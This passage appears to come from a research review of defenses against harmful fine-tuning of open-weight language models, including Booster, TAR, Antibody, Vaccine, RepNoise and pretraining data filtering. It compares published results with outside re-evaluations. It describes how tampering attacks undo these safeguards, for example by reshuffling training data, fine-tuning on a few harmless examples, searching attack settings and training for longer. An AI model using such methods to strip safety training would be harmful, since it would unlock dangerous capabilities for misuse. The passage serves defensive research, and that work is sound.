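Booster can leave the model worse off than no defense if its settings are bad. On the sentiment task with 10% harmful data, a simulated step of 0.1 gave a harmful score of 8.3, but a step of 0.5 gave 72.4. Raising λ from 5 to 20 lowered the score to 5.2, but raising it to 100 gave 77.2. The best values also vary with the customer's task, and the provider has to choose them before seeing any customers. Booster does need little harmful data. It scored 5.1 with 50 examples, although 20 examples gave 54.0.

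Simulating one step covers little of an attack that may last thousands. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), released a month before Booster, introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which simulates attacks of 64 steps and trains the original weights so that the attacked model still performs badly on the harmful task. Raising the harmful loss stopped only the first few steps of the simulated attack, and then the loss quickly fell again. For dangerous knowledge, TAR instead trains the attacked model to spread its probability evenly over possible next words, which worked through the whole simulation. After 26 kinds of attack, mostly lasting 500 steps, Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with TAR averaged 35.2% accuracy on biosecurity questions, compared with 70.5% for an undefended model and 25% for guessing. But TAR also lowered accuracy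 on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. It improved refusals less, with jailbreaks succeeding 63.9% of the time after fine-tuning attacks, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR was also less reliable against fine-tuning methods that need fewer resources, such as LoRA, and against some learning rates it hadn't trained against.

### Adding a second defense

A provider that controls the fine-tuning can follow Booster with another defense. When Huang and colleagues added Lisa in a test on school mathematics, the average harmful score across several proportions of harmful data fell from 11.5 to 1.9. Accuracy also fell, from 18.1% to 13.8%.

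Antibody builds the two stages to work together. Its safety training also looks for weights where the harmful loss is flat, but it adjusts the strength of the penalty at every step:

λₜ = max(0, ξ − s·g/‖s‖²)

The vector g is the gradient of the alignment loss, s is the gradient of the flatness penalty, and ξ is a fixed setting. If an ordinary safety step would already flatten the harmful loss enough, λₜ is zero and the penalty is not applied. If λₜ were constant, the update would be the same as Booster's. Before fine-tuning, Nguyen and colleagues measured smaller gradients on harmful examples than on harmless ones, as intended.

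During fine-tuning, Antibody gives less weight to examples that look harmful. For each prompt x and the customer's answer y, it compares the probability of that answer with the probability of a generic refusal:

r = log[π(y | x) / π(refusal | x)]

Here π is the probability the model assigns. Antibody converts each score r in a batch into a weight proportional to exp(r/τ), where a smaller τ makes the weights differ more. With τ = 1 and a batch of two examples, a harmless one scoring 2 and a harmful one scoring −2, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02. The weighting works only while the model is still more likely to refuse harmful prompts than to answer them, so Antibody's safety training also teaches the model to refuse after a simulated training step on harmful data. A disguised example that the model doesn't recognize as harmful could still get a high weight.

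Nguyen and colleagues tested Antibody on Llama-2-7B using mathematics data with 20% harmful examples. The harmful score fell from 23.9 with ordinary safety training to 13.0 when the flatness penalty was added, 4.4 when the weighting was also added, and 1.2 with the extra refusal training. Accuracy rose from 10.9% to 15.1%. Much of the protection came from the weighting, which an attacker with the model's weights could leave out. General instructions were again the hardest case, with a harmful score of 24.2, compared with 39.5 without the defense.

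Nguyen and colleagues found that the datasets behind the RepNoise and Booster experiments had overlaps between the examples for defense, attack and evaluation, so they built three separate sets to test Antibody. However, Antibody increased safety training from 1.0 to 5.8 hours and each customer's fine-tuning from 0.26 to 0.46 hours. They describe the second increase as marginal, but it makes every fine-tuning request take over 75% longer.

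Booster can also be combined with Vaccine, which trains a model to give safe answers while its representations are perturbed. Huang and colleagues tried this with only 500 alignment examples. On average across five sizes of customer dataset, the combination had a harmful score of 41.2, compared with 45.1 for Booster alone, and its accuracy was 0.7 points lower.

Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, tested a similar hybrid called VaccineBooster. Each training step calculates the safety gradient with Vaccine's perturbation, adds Booster's penalty, and takes about four passes through the model. After fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples, the hybrid's answers averaged 0.315 on OpenAI's moderation tool, where lower is safer, compared with 0.411 for Vaccine alone and 0.401 for Booster alone. But the hybrid refused only 20% of harmful prompts, while Booster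 alone refused 50%.

Akram and colleagues suggest that Vaccine mainly makes the content safer and Booster mainly preserves refusals, but their evidence is very thin. They used only ten prompts. The difference in refusals was five against two, and a second run of the same hybrid produced four. They did not include an undefended model for comparison. They also set λ to 0.001, whereas Huang and colleagues used 5, so Booster's penalty may have been too weak to have much effect.

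## Do the defenses hold when other researchers test them?

### How the authors rated each other's methods

Some of the first outside tests came from researchers proposing new defenses, who usually compare them with earlier ones. Rosati and colleagues applied Vaccine to Llama-2-7B-chat and attacked the model in six ways. After the weakest attack, the defended model scored 0.28 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for the undefended model. Vaccine made no real difference against the five stronger attacks, after which the defended model scored 0.70 to 0.76 and the undefended one 0.72 to 0.74.

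Huang and colleagues ran their own comparison when they introduced Booster. The table gives harmful scores for Llama2-7B when 10% of the customer's data was harmful. RepNoise is the only one of the four defenses that another group developed.

| Customer's data | No defense | RepNoise | Vaccine | Lisa | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 33.7 | 32.1 | 28.3 | 23.7 | 8.3 |
| News topics | 30.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 16.8 | 7.1 |
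| School mathematics | 14.8 | 16.6 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| General instructions (AlpacaEval) | 40.7 | 36.5 | 43.4 | 14.3 | 36.7 |
| Average | 30.0 | 28.1 | 25.2 | 15.0 | 14.6 |

Booster's lead comes entirely from the two classification tasks. On general instructions, Lisa did far better than Booster, and Vaccine did worse than no defense. The long training run on that task probably favors Lisa, which keeps training on safe answers, while protection added before fine-tuning wears off. Lisa and Booster almost tie when averaged over the four tasks, although Lisa's models were less accurate (57.2% against 60.7%). Lisa also nearly matched Booster on the sentiment task when the customer supplied 2,500 examples, with a harmful score of 51.5 against 50.9.

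The two papers' results differ most for RepNoise. In the RepNoise paper, it held the harmfulness score to 0.12 after training on 10,000 harmful examples. In the Booster paper, it barely helped against 100 harmful examples, and on another model, Qwen2-7B, it raised the harmful score from 25.5 to 33.9.

Rosati and colleagues started from a chat model that Meta had already safety-trained, and fine-tuned it on only harmful examples at higher learning rates. Huang and colleagues started from the base model, did the safety training themselves, and used LoRA throughout. The difference in attack strength can explain why Vaccine looked useful in one paper and useless in the other, but not why RepNoise failed against the milder attack.

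More likely, the RepNoise training did not work properly in the Booster experiments. Its creators had found it very sensitive to settings and random seeds, and LoRA may also have limited how thoroughly it could change the model. A shortage of data is less likely to be the cause, because RepNoise had worked before with 5,000 harmful examples, as many as Huang and colleagues had. Li and colleagues warn that Vaccine and Booster can also fail with the wrong settings, so any comparison partly measures how well each method was tuned.

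### Running the same attack again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the defended model that RepNoise's creators had released, so they did not have to tune the defense themselves. They kept the original code, data, attack settings and harmfulness classifier, and changed only the order of the training examples. The original code used the same order every time, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times.

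With the order fixed, Qi and colleagues reproduced the published results. With shuffling, the results varied widely, and at the two higher learning rates the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. The worst run is the one that matters because an attacker can keep that model and discard the others. Qi and colleagues then repeated the attacks with a widely used public training program instead of the custom one. The defense failed more consistently, and the model became about as harmful as an undefended one.

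They next trained the released RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples, none of which contained an answer to a harmful question. The model largely recovered its ability to answer harmful questions, although Rosati and colleagues had reported that RepNoise withstood attacks of this kind.

This is strong evidence against the claim that RepNoise removes harmful information. A hundred harmless examples can't teach a model how to commit a crime, so the training must have restored access to knowledge that was still in the weights. RepNoise may have removed some information, since the recovery was incomplete. But the result fits with the linear probes in the original paper, which found little sign of removal in the final model.

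TAR, the method that trains against long simulated attacks, did no better. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on it five times each. The best run of each raised the model's accuracy on biosecurity questions above 60%, close to its level before the defense. Training on text that TAR wasn't meant to suppress also restored much of the accuracy. Without further training, an early version of the defended model scored about 25%, no better than guessing, on questions in the standard format, but over 45% when the testers put the same questions in a chat format and read its full answers.

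Qi and colleagues also object to how the TAR results were reported. The main result was an average over many attacks, most of them variations on one method. An average is a suitable measure for a defender who faces a typical user, but not for one who faces a determined attacker, who needs only one attack that works.

### How the defenders replied

Huang and colleagues responded in the Booster paper that the failures of RepNoise and TAR are "corner attack cases" and that work on alignment-stage defenses should continue, even though such defenses will face unpredictable attacks. Continuing the work is reasonable, but calling the failures corner cases is hard to accept for open weights, because shuffling the training data is ordinary practice. That description is more defensible for a fine-tuning service, where the customer can't rerun the training at will.

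Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the defenses may make attacks harder in some cases, and that protection against weaker threats, such as accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning, would be worth having. They want each claim to specify the threat it covers, as the ratings for safes do. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes, but doesn't show that it would last an hour. RepNoise looks weak even against the weaker threats, since fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to undo much of its protection.

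*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), by RepNoise's lead author Rosati and others, proves that slowing down harmful training cannot give security guarantees for open weights. An attacker who adapts to the defense can undo it, and the effort required grows only linearly. According to the paper, such methods are still useful for preventing accidental loss of safeguards. Booster is designed to slow harmful training, so the result probably applies to it too.

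### Searching for the best attack

Qi and colleagues varied a handful of attacks by hand, but Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *TAMPERBENCH*. They tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, using a program to try 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and tampering method. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which rates each answer from 0 to 1 by how far it complies with the request and how specific and convincing it is.

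The search kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. When Hossain and colleagues dropped this limit, one attack reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%. A model that damaged would be of little use to an attacker, even if it answered harmful requests. With the limit, all 21 models still scored above 0.74 for harmfulness after at least one attack.

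Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using the default settings from the original papers. With Booster, the average score across the malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

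T-Vaccine, a version of Vaccine that uses fewer resources by perturbing only some layers, severely damaged the two Llama models' general abilities. Their MMLU-Pro scores fell from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09, which is no better than guessing, and attacks still raised average harmfulness to at least 0.70. The default settings may partly explain these results, since T-Vaccine's main experiments used the older Llama2-7B, but a developer who followed the published method could run into the same problems.

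The Booster paper never claimed that the method would stop an attacker this strong, so Hossain and colleagues also ran a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. They searched for the Booster settings that best resisted it, then searched again for the best attack on the newly defended model. On Qwen3-8B, tuning the default settings cut the score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On Llama-3-8B, the score fell only from 0.56 to 0.41. After the full-strength attack, all three models scored at least 0.82 with either the default or the tuned settings.

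The Qwen3 result is encouraging for fine-tuning services, because a customer who slips a few harmful examples into a short run is much like this weaker attacker. But the provider would have to attack its own models to find settings that work. It would learn very little from checking whether they refuse harmful prompts before an attack. In the small test by Akram and colleagues, every defended model refused all the harmful prompts before the attack, and differences appeared only afterward.

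TamperBench does not cover RepNoise, Lisa or the original Vaccine, and none of the defended models it covers had more than 8 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues also attacked two larger undefended models. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version under the same kind of attack, so size alone doesn't seem to make a model harder to tamper with.

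### Training for longer

An attacker can also keep training instead of searching for good settings. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defenses, including Vaccine and Booster, to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each defended model for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples and measured its harmfulness and general ability at 21 points along the way. They did this at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs.

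In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release. Even a slight increase meets that criterion, and the smallest rise in the StrongREJECT score was only 0.022, so a comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. On Llama-2-7B-chat defended with Vaccine, the score rose from 0.013 to 0.393 while the model's general ability improved. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass over the data, at about the same point as in the undefended model, which suggests that the defenses often delayed the increase only a little.

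The one clear exception was VAA, which emphasizes the safety examples a model handles worst. It kept Zephyr-7B below 0.07 at every point. However, the defended Zephyr had lost much of its usefulness before the attack began, with an accuracy of 0.425 on general questions compared with 0.664 for the ordinary one. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, and Qi and colleagues had shown how much single runs can vary, but chance is unlikely to explain 72 results in the same direction.

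They did not test RepNoise, but Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) did in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuning attacks succeeded 76.6% of the time with no defense, 75.8% with RepNoise, 71.8% with Booster and 56.8% with Vaccine. Vaccine did better than Booster here, which reverses their average ranking in the Booster paper and is another reason not to trust a ranking from any single setup.

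A defense can also appear to last because it has broken the model. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, try to catch this by scoring a model throughout an attack of T steps:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) · Capability(t) dt

Safety is the share of biosecurity questions the model gets wrong at step t, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The two are multiplied, so a model scores well only if it is safe and useful at the same step. TAR averaged 0.917 on safety but 0.144 on capability, and it came last of 11 models. The best of the three defended models, trained with latent adversarial training, scored 0.321, while an undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. With only 100 questions per test and slightly different base models, that difference is too small to count as an improvement.

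### Thousands of steps, or several hundred?

Developers of tamper-resistant models often report that their defenses survive thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. According to Hossain and colleagues, a review led by Stephen Casper found that the best defenses last only several hundred steps when outsiders attack them. Work by Qi and colleagues suggests this is because developers tend to test a fixed list of attacks, while an outsider looks for the one that works. Step counts are also a rough measure, since one step can process eight examples or sixty-four.

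Even the larger step counts would delay an attacker only briefly. Thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to the review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The review also found that few developers test their models against adversarial fine-tuning before release. OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model it identified whose developer had reported doing so.

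The best result for resistance comes from a different approach, which keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering out documents related to biological threats. They used a list of key terms to flag suspicious documents. The stricter filter removed everything flagged, about 8% of the main training data, while the milder one used a classifier to keep some harmless documents in the last phase of training. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required, and the models did as well on unrelated subjects as a model trained on unfiltered data.

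The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed. This was more than ten times what the post-training defenses in the same study could withstand. Training the filtered models on unrelated Wikipedia text, the test that RepNoise had failed, did not bring the dangerous knowledge back, as one would expect if it was missing. The same test quickly undid circuit breaking, a defense that scrambles a model's internal representations of harmful text.

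A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics cards, so a patient attacker could train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues were also testing their own method, mostly with multiple-choice questions on a single subject. The history of RepNoise and TAR is a good reason to wait for outside tests.

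Filtering also can't replace the other defenses for a model that already exists, because it requires retraining from scratch. It limits what a model knows rather than changing what it refuses, so it would probably do little about requests that need no specialist knowledge, such as writing a threatening message.
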